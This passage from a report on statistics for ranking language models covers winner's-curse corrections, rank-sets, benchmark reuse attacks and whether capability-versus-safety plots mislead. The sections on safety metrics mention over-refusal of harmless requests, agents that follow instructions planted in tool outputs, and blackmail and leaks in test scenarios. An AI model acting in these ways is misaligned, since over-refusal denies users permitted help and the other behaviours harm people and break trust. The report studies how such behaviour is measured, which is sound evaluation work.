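3. Average this excess over 5,000 draws and multiply by √(268/500), because a full-size test is less noisy.

The correction lowered the two leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. That 0.9-point drop is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025, which had a median of 0.8 points. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed model came first in 26.4%.

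Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 14 benchmarks. The correction to the winner's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven benchmarks. Twelve benchmarks had more than one model in the top tier. The largest correction was on LiveBench's instruction-following test, which has only 50 tasks and had 19 of 81 models in its top tier. To check the method, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

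The size of the top tier depends on the confidence level. On SWE-bench Verified, it grows from 13 models with 80% intervals to 24 with 95% and 29 with 99%. The method also does not account for variation between runs or any leakage of test questions into training data.

Undominated sets are also subject to the winner's curse. A model that alone has the highest measured score on any metric is always in the set, even if luck raised that score.

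Resampling assumes that the questions are a fair sample from a larger pool, but somebody chose what kinds of question to include. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested how much that choice matters on five benchmarks. They looked for questions on which some model families, such as Llama or Qwen, did better than their general ability predicted. They then rescored the models on the half of the questions that showed this effect least and, for comparison, on 1,000 random halves. Every half kept the original mix of subjects and difficulty.

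| Benchmark | Close pairs reversed, selected half | Close pairs reversed, random half (median) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

Close pairs here are models from different families that score within one point of each other on the full benchmark. The overall rankings hardly changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families reversed. No family gained consistently, so the result doesn't suggest that the benchmarks favour one developer. The result also shows that a confidence interval based on random sampling understates the uncertainty about a close pair on four of the five benchmarks. Even halving the test at random (the random column) reversed between a ninth and a third of close pairs.

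Agent leaderboards have the same problem. Huang took the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified and tested whether the public records support a winner in each of the 45 pairs when every repository has equal weight. A winner needed a 95% interval that excluded zero and a lead of at least 2 points. Only five pairs had a stable winner. For 39 the evidence was too weak or the gap too small, and for one the result depended on how the repositories were weighted. When Huang required simultaneous confidence across all 45 pairs, none had a winner. Close scores are expected among the top ten of 134 entries, so the result doesn't mean that the leaderboard can't separate good agents from poor ones.

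A ranking can be stable when the gaps between models are large, even if the confidence intervals are wider than they first seemed. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares research ideas from four language models, using 1,200 pairs divided into 200 groups by shared background literature. Resampling whole groups instead of single pairs widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27%, but the models kept the same order in all 10,000 resamples.

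### Two kinds of accuracy

Whether a lead counts as noise depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency NIST by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which describes performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which describes performance across the wider pool of similar questions.

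Suppose a model always answers 100 of 200 questions correctly and always fails the other 100. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, and rerunning the test would give the same result. The estimate of its generalized accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points, because another 200 questions might include more that it can answer. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence doesn't show which has the higher generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

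The NIST researchers also fitted a generalized linear mixed model to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. This statistical model estimates each AI system's ability and each question's difficulty, treating the difficulties as random draws. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. It also separated differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but they were less consistent on individual questions about logical fallacies than on questions about a table of penguins. Repeated runs would therefore help more on the logical fallacies task, while extra questions would help more on the penguins task.

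Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, measured these kinds of variation. They ran four language models on a question-answering test in several languages, sampled five answers to each question, and resampled the questions. Averaged over languages, the choice of questions produced a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.2 points, and rerunning the model produced one of 0.4 to 0.8. For Gemma 2 9B, counting both raised the total standard deviation from 0.95 to 1.21 points. Differences between languages were much larger, with standard deviations of 5 to 12 points, so a claim about languages in general needs a wider margin than a claim about the languages tested.

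An evaluator who adds error estimates to a front has to decide which sources of error to include. If the front describes only the benchmark and languages tested, error from repeated runs may be enough. If it is meant to guide use elsewhere, the estimates also have to include error from the choice of questions, and perhaps from the choice of tasks.

### Rank-sets

With a single metric there are no trade-offs to settle, but noise can still leave pairs unranked. A rank-set reports the resulting range of positions for each model. If *k* models are in the comparison, a model's rank-set runs from

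1 + (the number of models shown to be better) to *k* − (the number of models shown to be worse)

Replacing "shown to be better" with "dominates" gives the ranks that a partial order allows. On capability and safety, no model dominates B, and B dominates D and E, so B can rank anywhere from first to third. D can rank from second to fourth, and E is always fifth. More data can narrow a rank-set, but not a range that comes from dominance.

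*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* estimates each model's win rate from many votes by a language model acting as judge, then corrects for the judge's error using the cases that people also voted on. This gives an ellipsoidal joint confidence region that contains all the true win rates with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The order of two models counts as settled if no point in the region gives them equal win rates. In large samples, all the rank-sets are correct at once with at least the chosen probability.

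In experiments with votes from Chatbot Arena and three judge models, rank-sets based only on a judge's votes often contradicted the human ranking, and corrected rank-sets did so less often. Adding more votes from a biased judge narrows a rank-set but does not remove the bias.

A reader who cares about only one model can use narrower intervals. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* distinguishes a marginal set, which covers the rank of one model chosen beforehand, from simultaneous sets, which cover the ranks of all the models together. With 20 models, a marginal set requires 19 pairwise comparisons, while simultaneous sets require 190. A published leaderboard should use simultaneous sets, because many readers will pick out whichever model looks most interesting.

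### Robust quantile sets

Ordinary quantile sets allow a range of weights but treat the scores as exact. Hitaj, Mastrogiacomo and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multivariate Quantiles in Ranking Problems*, let both vary. The evaluator lists possible ranges of weights and a neighbourhood of possible scores, such as every score profile within a fixed distance of the measured one. The robust version of the cone distribution function is then

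*F*robust(*z*) = minimum, over all listed weight ranges and all possible scores *X′* of the population, of *F*(*z*)

The robust quantile set at level *p* contains every profile *z* for which this minimum is at least *p*. It is still convex, and raising *p* can't add profiles to it. If the original weights and scores are among the possibilities, the robust set is never larger than the ordinary quantile set.

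Suppose that, for the five models, any weights are admissible and every score, including B's own, could be wrong by up to *e* points. B's cone rank stays at 4 while *e* is at most 2.5. Above 2.5, A and C can both overtake B at equal weights, so its rank falls to 3. Above 5, D can overtake B as well, and the rank falls to 2.

Hitaj and colleagues applied the method to 21 investment portfolios, scored on expected return, protection against losses, and liquidity. They used three judges' weights, three altered versions of those weights, and six random alterations of the scores, each of at most 0.15 percentage points. The table shows the number of portfolios in each quantile set.

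| Level *p* | Ordinary quantile set | Robust quantile set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15 | 11 |
| 0.4 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2 |

The same three portfolios stayed at the top, while the tie for last place grew from three to six. One portfolio with good loss protection but the lowest liquidity went from matching or beating at least 12 of the 21 portfolios to matching or beating only five. Uneven profiles like this one are affected most, because a small change in the weights can move them past many others.

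Hitaj and colleagues also compared two ways of treating uncertain weights. One takes the worst result across the separate weight ranges, and the other merges the ranges into one, which also allows compromises between them. Merging can lower a portfolio's rank but never raise it, and in the example it increased the tie for last place from six portfolios to seven. Their conclusion reverses the two methods, but their proof and results table both show that merging gives the less decisive ranking.

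The method's main weakness is that the evaluator must also choose the size of the neighbourhood, and the worst case has no probability attached. Six random alterations may also miss the worst one. An evaluator could get a guarantee by using a simultaneous 95% confidence region as the neighbourhood and letting the model's own scores vary within it. But a simple region can be too cautious. With a standard error of 2 points, covering all ten scores in the example requires a margin of 5.6 points on each, which lowers B's guaranteed cone rank to 2. The pairwise comparisons above confirmed that B dominates D, but the 5.6-point margin does not, because it allows B's score to be far too high and D's far too low at the same time.

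### Metrics that measure something else

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks and found recurring problems in how the benchmarks defined, tested and scored their subjects, including safety and robustness. Ulurmak and Kurban cite that review's findings that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on data chosen for convenience and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They also note that a test can give the same score every time and still miss most of what it is supposed to cover, so small error bars do not establish construct validity.

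Researchers can check a score's validity by asking whether it agrees with other tests of the same thing and differs from tests of other things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies these two checks to 56 benchmarks. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines the more basic question of whether a tendency to refuse harmful requests exists as a single measurable trait. It studies HarmBench, one of five benchmarks that the HELM Safety suite averages into one number. Readers commonly take that number as a measure of how safe a model is.

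Huang's other examples show that results labeled "success rate" can vary widely depending on how a test is run and scored. AgentRewardBench records whether web agents completed their tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded most often according to human experts, but a GPT-4o-mini judge put GPT-4o first. The judge overstated success by 7.9 points on average, and an automatic checker understated it by 8.6. On tau2-bench, a customer service test, counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds raised scores by 18 to 20 points. One model's score on the telecom tasks ranged from 42% to 99% across four ways of running the test.

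A bad metric can distort an undominated set more than an average. An error of 50 points on one metric changes an equal-weight average of ten metrics by only 5 points, but a lead on one metric is enough to keep a model in an undominated set. If the honesty test, which puts D and E in the set, actually measured how briefly a model answers, a reader would wrongly conclude that D and E are unusually honest.

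A set can keep the metrics separate until the end, so an auditor who finds a bad one can remove it and recompute. An evaluator can also publish the front with each metric left out in turn. This shows which metrics the result depends on, though not which ones are valid.

### Reusing a benchmark with several metrics

Publishing results on several metrics can also make later results less reliable. Developers study the scores of earlier models before they submit new ones, and after many rounds their models may be fitted to the quirks of one test set. With a single score, a known defence is to announce a result only when it beats the previous record by a clear margin. Most submissions then tell developers almost nothing about the test set, which needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

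Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this defence weakens as metrics are added. Records become much more common when readers may weight the metrics however they like. For example, three submissions might score (90, 10), (60, 60) and (10, 90) on two metrics, in that order. The second beats the first by 10 points at equal weights, and the third beats both by at least 30 points when only the second metric counts. All three set records, and each record gives developers more information about the hidden questions.

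The number of possible clear records can grow exponentially with the number of metrics, so in the worst case the required test set does too. This growth stops when the number of metrics is roughly proportional to log *k*, where *k* is the number of submissions, and the test set is on the order of √*k*. A hundredfold increase in submissions then requires a test set ten times as large. This holds even if the evaluator reveals only the name of a nearly best model under each weighting.

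They also attacked stored results from four real benchmark suites:

1. Choose two models that make different mistakes.
2. Build thousands of routers, each of which sends every question to one of the two models at random.
3. Submit the routers and keep those that do well according to the published feedback.
4. Build a final router that follows the majority of those kept.

A false winner is a final router that comes first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. One version of the attack used the score profiles of routers that no earlier submission dominated. The other used only new records on the average score.

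| Suite | False winners, undominated profiles published | False winners, only average records published |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The attack used 32,768 submissions per trial, or 2,048 for LiveBench, which is far more than an honest developer would make. Allouah and Duchi do not determine how often ordinary development causes the same problem, and earlier studies of single-score leaderboards found little of it. The last column also shows that a single score does not guarantee safety. The comparison between the columns is still fair because the attacker submitted the same routers in both cases.

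Evaluators should publish more than a composite score, because readers need the separate scores to apply their own weights. A full table of scores gives an attacker at least as much information as a front does. Limiting submissions and keeping some questions in reserve are better responses than publishing only a composite. Restricting the admissible weights also helps, because fewer submissions can then set a record. Requiring a clear improvement before publishing helps only partly. With a margin of half a point, false winners on HELM Capabilities fell to 66.8% with undominated profiles and to 8.4% with average records. Larger margins start to hide real progress.

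### The case against sets

A large set can still be useful if it excludes a large share of the models. Critics can object that sets are often too large to guide a choice, as with the 487 undominated models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and allowing for error would make that set larger. Defenders can reply that its size shows how little the scores narrow the choice until someone accepts a trade-off. The set also excludes 1,661 models, which helps a buyer who then applies their own weights. When nearly every model is in the set, as tends to happen with ten or more metrics, it adds almost nothing to the table of scores. The evaluator should then narrow the range of weights, group the metrics or set minimum scores, and explain the choice.

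A more damaging objection is that a set can include a poor model because it leads on one trivial metric, as E does on honesty. A developer could exploit this by tuning a weak model to win one easy test and then advertising it as "on the Pareto front". A small and defensible assumption, that every metric must have at least 10% of the weight, removes E. D then ties with E when honesty has 80% of the weight and beats it under all other allowed weights. A, B, C and D remain. The objection therefore succeeds against an undominated set that allows any weights, including zero, but largely fails once the evaluator sets a minimum weight for every metric. Even then, someone has to decide which metrics are important enough to include.

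Readers can still turn a set back into a ranking by averaging the columns or assuming that the first model listed is the best. This matters less when a company picks weights to choose a model for its own use, because it knows what they are. But if a journalist or an official averages the columns and passes on only the resulting order, their readers can be misled by weights they didn't choose and can't see, just as they could be by a publisher's ranking with hidden weights. The publisher can't prevent this, but listing the models in the set alphabetically and stating which weights put each one first would make it less likely to happen by accident.

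## Where two axes misrepresent a large benchmark suite

A plot of capability against safety shows the Pareto front and each model's distance from it without ranking the models, but it requires reducing all the metrics to two numbers per model. This reduction can make one model appear to dominate another when it doesn't on the full set of metrics, and it sometimes hides real dominance.

### Three ways to get two axes

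The simplest way to reduce a benchmark suite to two axes is to choose two metrics and leave out the rest. If one model dominates another on the full suite, it still does on the two chosen metrics, unless the models tie on both. But leaving out metrics can also add dominance relations that don't hold on the full suite. In the five-model example, leaving out honesty adds five such relations.

Another way is to average the metrics in two groups. Here are the five models with safety and honesty averaged:

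| Model | Capability | Average of safety and honesty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 65 |
| B | 80 | 72.5 |
| C | 60 | 75 |
| D | 70 | 72.5 |
| E | 50 | 65 |

On these axes, B dominates D, and the other four models all dominate E. D and E now look like models nobody should choose, although E is the most honest of the five and D is the second most honest. B and D tie on the second axis because B's 10-point lead on safety cancels D's 10-point lead on honesty. A and E tie for the same reason.

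The third way is to choose the axes with a statistical method. Principal component analysis forms weighted sums of the metrics, usually after rescaling them to have the same spread. The first component is the sum that captures the most variation between models, and the second captures the most of what is left. The weights can be negative, so a higher value isn't always better. If all the weights in the first component are positive, the second must have at least one negative weight. A model can therefore beat another on every metric and still be lower on the second component.

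For the five models, two components capture 97% of the variation. The first gives positive weights to capability and safety and a negative weight to honesty. If a reader treats higher as better on both components, the plot ranks five of the ten pairs, although all ten are incomparable. The direction of a component is arbitrary, and if the first is reversed so that honesty has a positive weight, the plot ranks the other five pairs instead.

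### How many axes an order needs

Better axes might avoid these errors. The order dimension of a group of models is the smallest number of axes that can represent their partial order exactly, meaning that one model is at least as good as another on every axis if and only if it is at least as good on every metric. *Navigating Posets with Few Maps* (2026) uses this definition. The axes can use any numbers, not just averages of the metrics. Equivalently, the order dimension is the smallest number of complete rankings that agree on exactly the pairs that dominance ranks. *Ordered Sets for Data Analysis* (2019) gives Dushnik and Miller's proof that every partial order can be built from complete rankings in this way.

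The five models have an order dimension of two. One axis can rank them by honesty and the other in reverse. The plot then correctly shows that no model dominates another, but the only other information it shows is the honesty ranking. The same method works for any pool of mutually incomparable models, even on a hundred metrics. If all the metrics rank the models identically, one axis is enough. The order dimension can't exceed the number of metrics, but it can be much lower, so a large suite doesn't necessarily need many axes.

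Two axes can nevertheless be too few for just three metrics. Here are six invented models, three of them specialists and three generalists:

| Model | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| S2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| S3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| G1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| G2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| G3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Each generalist dominates the two specialists whose numbers differ from its own. It is incomparable with the specialist that shares its number, because that specialist beats it on one metric.

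Suppose two axes could represent this order. G1 doesn't dominate S1, so S1 must be above G1 on some axis. Likewise, S2 must be above G2 on some axis, and S3 above G3. With three pairs and two axes, two of the pairs must share an axis. Suppose they are the first two. On that axis, S1 is above G1, and G1 is at least level with S2 because it dominates S2. Likewise, S2 is above G2, and G2 is at least level with S1. This puts S1 above itself, which is impossible. The same argument applies to any other two pairs, so the order needs three axes.

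Any two-axis plot of these models therefore contains at least one error, but some contain more than others. Leaving out metric 3 keeps all six true dominance relations but adds five false ones. A better plot puts the specialists at (4, 1), (1, 4) and (2, 2) and the generalists at (3, 6), (6, 3) and (5, 5). Its only error is that G3 appears to dominate S3.

*Drawing Order Diagrams Through Two-Dimension Extension* (2019) studies this kind of repair, which adds relations until two axes are enough. Deciding whether a given number of additions is enough is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large pool. Checking whether two axes already suffice is much easier. The analyst lists every statement of the form "this model is above that one on some axis" that the incomparable pairs require, then links any two that can't hold on the same axis. Two axes are enough exactly when the statements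 can be split into two groups with no links within either. In the six-model example, the three statements about S1 and G1, S2 and G2, and S3 and G3 are all linked to one another, so no such split exists.

The example extends to any number of metrics, with *k* specialists and *k* generalists needing *k* axes. But *Enumerating minimal dominating sets in the (in)comparability graphs of bounded dimension posets* (2020) notes that some orders need many axes without containing this pattern, so failing to find it doesn't show that a few axes are enough.

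The pattern also occurs in real safety results. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran several safety benchmarks for AI agents on the same 18 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model judges whether recorded agent sessions are unsafe, and the score used here is the share of harmless sessions it calls harmless. InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists instructions planted in the output of its tools. AgentHarm measures how little of a harmful task an agent completes. The last column gives accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

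| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-Lite | 94 | 88 | 76 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 76 | 87 | 51 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 71 | 62 | 68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 31 | 39 | 50 |
| Mistral Nemo | 80 | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 58 | 78 | 24 | 33 |

Each of the top three models dominates two of the bottom three. Nova-Lite fails to dominate Llama 3.3 because of GPQA, GPT-4.1-mini fails to dominate Mistral Nemo because of R-Judge, and Gemini fails to dominate Mixtral because of InjecAgent. No two-axis plot can reproduce this pattern of dominance exactly. The smallest gap is 4 points, between GPT-4.1-mini and Mistral Nemo on R-Judge, so a rerun could break the pattern.

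### The case for few axes

Order dimension is a strict standard, because six such models in a pool of thousands are enough to rule out an exact plot. A plot can still be a good approximation if most metrics rank most models in much the same way, and there is a lot of evidence that capability metrics do.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the group's Capabilities Index. The first component captured about half of the variation, and all its weights were positive. The second was barely larger than random data would produce, and the rest looked like noise. The second component gave positive weight to tests of agents, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to some tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the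 name "Claudiness".

Epoch filled in missing scores using the five nearest neighbours in the data, which may have made the table more regular than complete results would be. But the second component seems to describe a real pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that recent Claude models have the same strength in software engineering. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored within a point of their general level there.

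Benchmark scores also correlate strongly. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. One benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would put the later model ahead. Some pairs had as few as five models in common.

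This agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. For each benchmark, a statistical model fits an S-shaped curve that links the index to the expected score. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index even if it is very capable in its own field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* therefore recalculates the index from the benchmarks in one field. For example, a model might have a mathematics index of 160 but a general index of 155.

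Other analyses of capability find an even larger first component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined 96 configurations of recent models, in which the same model can appear at several reasoning settings. The first component explained 79.4% of the variation across twelve benchmarks, and every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. Standard tests for the number of factors to keep supported only one.

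### Evidence for more axes

Zhu also left out each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the others, using either one factor or three. With linear methods, which predicted best, three factors gave smaller errors, both on the four benchmarks that imitate paid work and on the other eight. The improvement was modest, and it reversed with methods based on decision trees. Still, the scores probably contain useful information that one axis misses, even though the usual statistical test supported keeping only one factor.

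Release date also accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor, and adjusting for date reduced the factor's share of the common variation by 15 percentage points. A buyer choosing among models released this month can't rely on the part of the agreement between benchmarks that comes from progress over time.

A four-axis version of the Capabilities Index predicts held-out scores much better than a one-axis version. Its axes are abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. The four-axis version includes human test-takers, who tend to find the puzzles easy and the science questions hard. Many models show the opposite pattern, and no single index can produce both orders. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new release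 in a model family tends to improve on the last. The better predictions support using more than one axis, but not necessarily these four.

Researchers disagree about the number of axes partly because they study different models and tests. Zhu cites earlier studies that found one, three and eight factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews some of the same studies, including one that separated language modelling, comprehension and reasoning.

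The ADeLe Team's method rates how much of each of 18 abilities a task demands. The team argues that factor methods are unsuited to AI because the population of models keeps changing. If nearly all current models have an ability, or nearly all lack it, it explains none of the differences between them and no factor will represent it. A safety weakness that every model shares would therefore be missing from a plot of components, however serious it was. The 18 abilities avoid this problem because experts defined them in advance, but the experts' choice is a judgment. The team supports that choice mainly by showing that the resulting profiles predict success on new tasks fairly well.

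Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024. The first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, so they are only suggestive. He also removed the first component from five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten. These correlations are weaker evidence of trade-offs than they appear, because when the first component weights five benchmarks almost equally, each model's remaining scores must sum to nearly zero. That alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

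### Why explained variance doesn't limit the errors

The share of variation that a plot's axes capture, which reports often cite to defend the plot, doesn't limit how many pairs of models the plot ranks wrongly. Suppose nine metrics agree exactly on every model's score, and a tenth ranks the models in reverse order with the same spacing. One component then captures 100% of the variation, because any one of a model's ten scores determines the rest. But the single axis ranks every pair of models, even though every pair is incomparable because the tenth metric always disagrees with the other nine.

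The problem remains even when all the metrics agree fairly well. If twelve metrics have normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.8 with one another, the first component captures 82% of the variation. But only about 43% of pairs of models are comparable, so ranking the models by that component would order the other 57% without support from dominance. These assumptions are plausible, since Zhu's twelve benchmarks had an average rank correlation of 0.79 and a first component of 79.4%.

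Two axes can explain most of the variance in a suite's scores and still misrepresent which models dominate others. Most of the variance comes from large gaps between strong and weak models, while dominance depends on the direction of every gap, however small. Readers can't tell from a high explained variance whether the gaps the axes leave out are small, or whether they fall on a metric that matters.

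Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* how much a single axis can disadvantage individual models. They analysed 4,272 models on 56 of the 57 subjects in MMLU. The median correlation between two subjects was 0.916. Their method estimates a separate ability for each subject but pulls these estimates towards a common ordering as far as the data support it. They then forced all the subjects to share one ordering and compared the resulting overall ranking with the one from their method.

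The two rankings had a correlation of 0.938, yet 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places, and their median rank went from 234 to 1,399. Many questions separated strong from weak models within one subject but didn't fit the common ordering, so the version forced to use that ordering gave them no weight. It ignored 30% of the questions, compared with 20% for the more flexible version. College mathematics differed most from the overall ranking, with a correlation of 0.44.

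Most of these models are community variants of a few base models, so they are a poor guide to how commercial models differ. Of the top 20 models in the flexible ranking, 17 belong to a series whose unusually high scores people had already questioned on the leaderboard's forum. Leaked test questions could explain some of the disagreement. Two components captured 55% of the variation between the subjects' orderings, so even a second axis would have omitted much of it.

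### Whether safety fits on one axis

A plot of capability against safety assumes that the safety metrics belong together and that they measure something other than capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested the second assumption. They used the first principal component of scores on twelve capability benchmarks as a capability score, then correlated it with scores on safety benchmarks across about two dozen chat models. Higher safety scores mean safer behaviour in every row.

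| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

The shape of the plot therefore depends on which benchmarks go into the safety average. Safety would appear to rise with capability if the average used ETHICS and TruthfulQA, but to fall if it used MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy. Ren and colleagues named their paper after the risk that developers present improvements in general capability as progress on safety. A safety metric that correlates highly with capability can still be useful to someone deploying a model, but plotting it on a second axis adds little information to the first.

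More recent work casts doubt on the first assumption as well. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and looked for common factors among the 134 with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three 77%. They chose three, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, though one version of their test for the number of factors supported only two.

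Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. On an average of such tests, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 35% of harmless ones scores 65, and so does a model that refuses 35% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones. The two sit at the same height on the safety axis, although the first is nearly useless for medical questions and the second is dangerous.

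Grouping the safety benchmarks by name wouldn't solve this. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test whether models refuse harmful requests, but in the analysis Do-Not-Answer fell in the same group as TruthfulQA, and AdvBench in the same group as a test of health questions. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01), so a model's average across the two doesn't describe how it does on either.

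The results for agents are less settled. Wang and colleagues found a median correlation of only 0.22 between the benchmarks they compared. Their test found no common factors, though 18 models are too few to rule them out. Their measure of general knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success on customer service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they added newer models, the correlation changed to −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and to 0.34 for resisting jailbreaks. A plot of knowledge against safety could slope up or down, depending on the safety test and the models included.

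A plot of only a few models can also suggest a trade-off that isn't there. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64 with seven models but 0.02 with 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, either positive or negative.

The scoring formula can affect whether a test appears to measure safety or capability. R-Judge scores based only on harmless sessions correlated 0.16 with MMLU. Scoring the same answers by average accuracy on harmless and unsafe sessions raised the correlation to 0.71.

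### Checks for a two-axis plot

The most direct check is to count the pairs of models that the plot ranks but the full profiles don't, along with any true dominance relations that the plot loses. The table shows these counts for the 153 pairs among Wang and colleagues' 18 models, using their published scores on R-Judge, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and GPQA.

| Axes | Pairs ranked | Ranked pairs that are really incomparable | Undominated models |
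|---|---|---|---|
| All four scores | 33 | 0 | 8 |
| GPQA and AgentHarm | 85 | 52 | 4 |
| GPQA and InjecAgent | 92 | 59 | 3 |
| GPQA and R-Judge | 106 | 73 | 1 |
| GPQA and average of the three safety scores | 113 | 80 | 1 |

Every plot keeps all the true dominance relations but adds a larger number of false ones. The plot that uses the safety average looks the most balanced, but it adds the most false relations. It shows OpenAI's o3-mini as the only undominated model, although seven others are also undominated on the full scores.

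The evaluator should check how large the hidden leads are, because some added relations only hide differences small enough to be noise. Nova-Lite, for example, is off the front on the last plot although it beats o3-mini by 1 point on InjecAgent, and few readers would object to ignoring that. In 67 of the 80 added relations, however, the model that looks worse is at least 5 points ahead on one of the safety tests. The largest hidden lead is 65 points, on AgentHarm, where Llama 3.1 8B scores 89 and Mistral Large, which appears to dominate it, scores 24. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well through incompetence, but readers can take that into account only if they can see the score.

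An evaluator who plots components should also publish the weights, state which direction is better on each axis, and count lost relations as well as added ones. If a metric on which higher is better has a negative weight, improving on that metric lowers a model's score on the axis. An axis like Claudiness describes a model's type, so it shouldn't be used to draw a front.

Repeating the count without one developer's models shows whether the overall pattern depends on a few results. In Wang and colleagues' data, the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm ranged from −0.22 to 0.39, depending on which developer was removed.

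If a plot fails these checks, adding a second plot may be enough to fix the problem. A plot of GPQA against AgentHarm and another of InjecAgent against R-Judge together show all four scores. One model dominates another only if it is at least as good on all four and better on at least one, so a reader who checks both plots can avoid all 80 false relations. Ten metrics would require five plots, and a table of scores would probably be easier to read.
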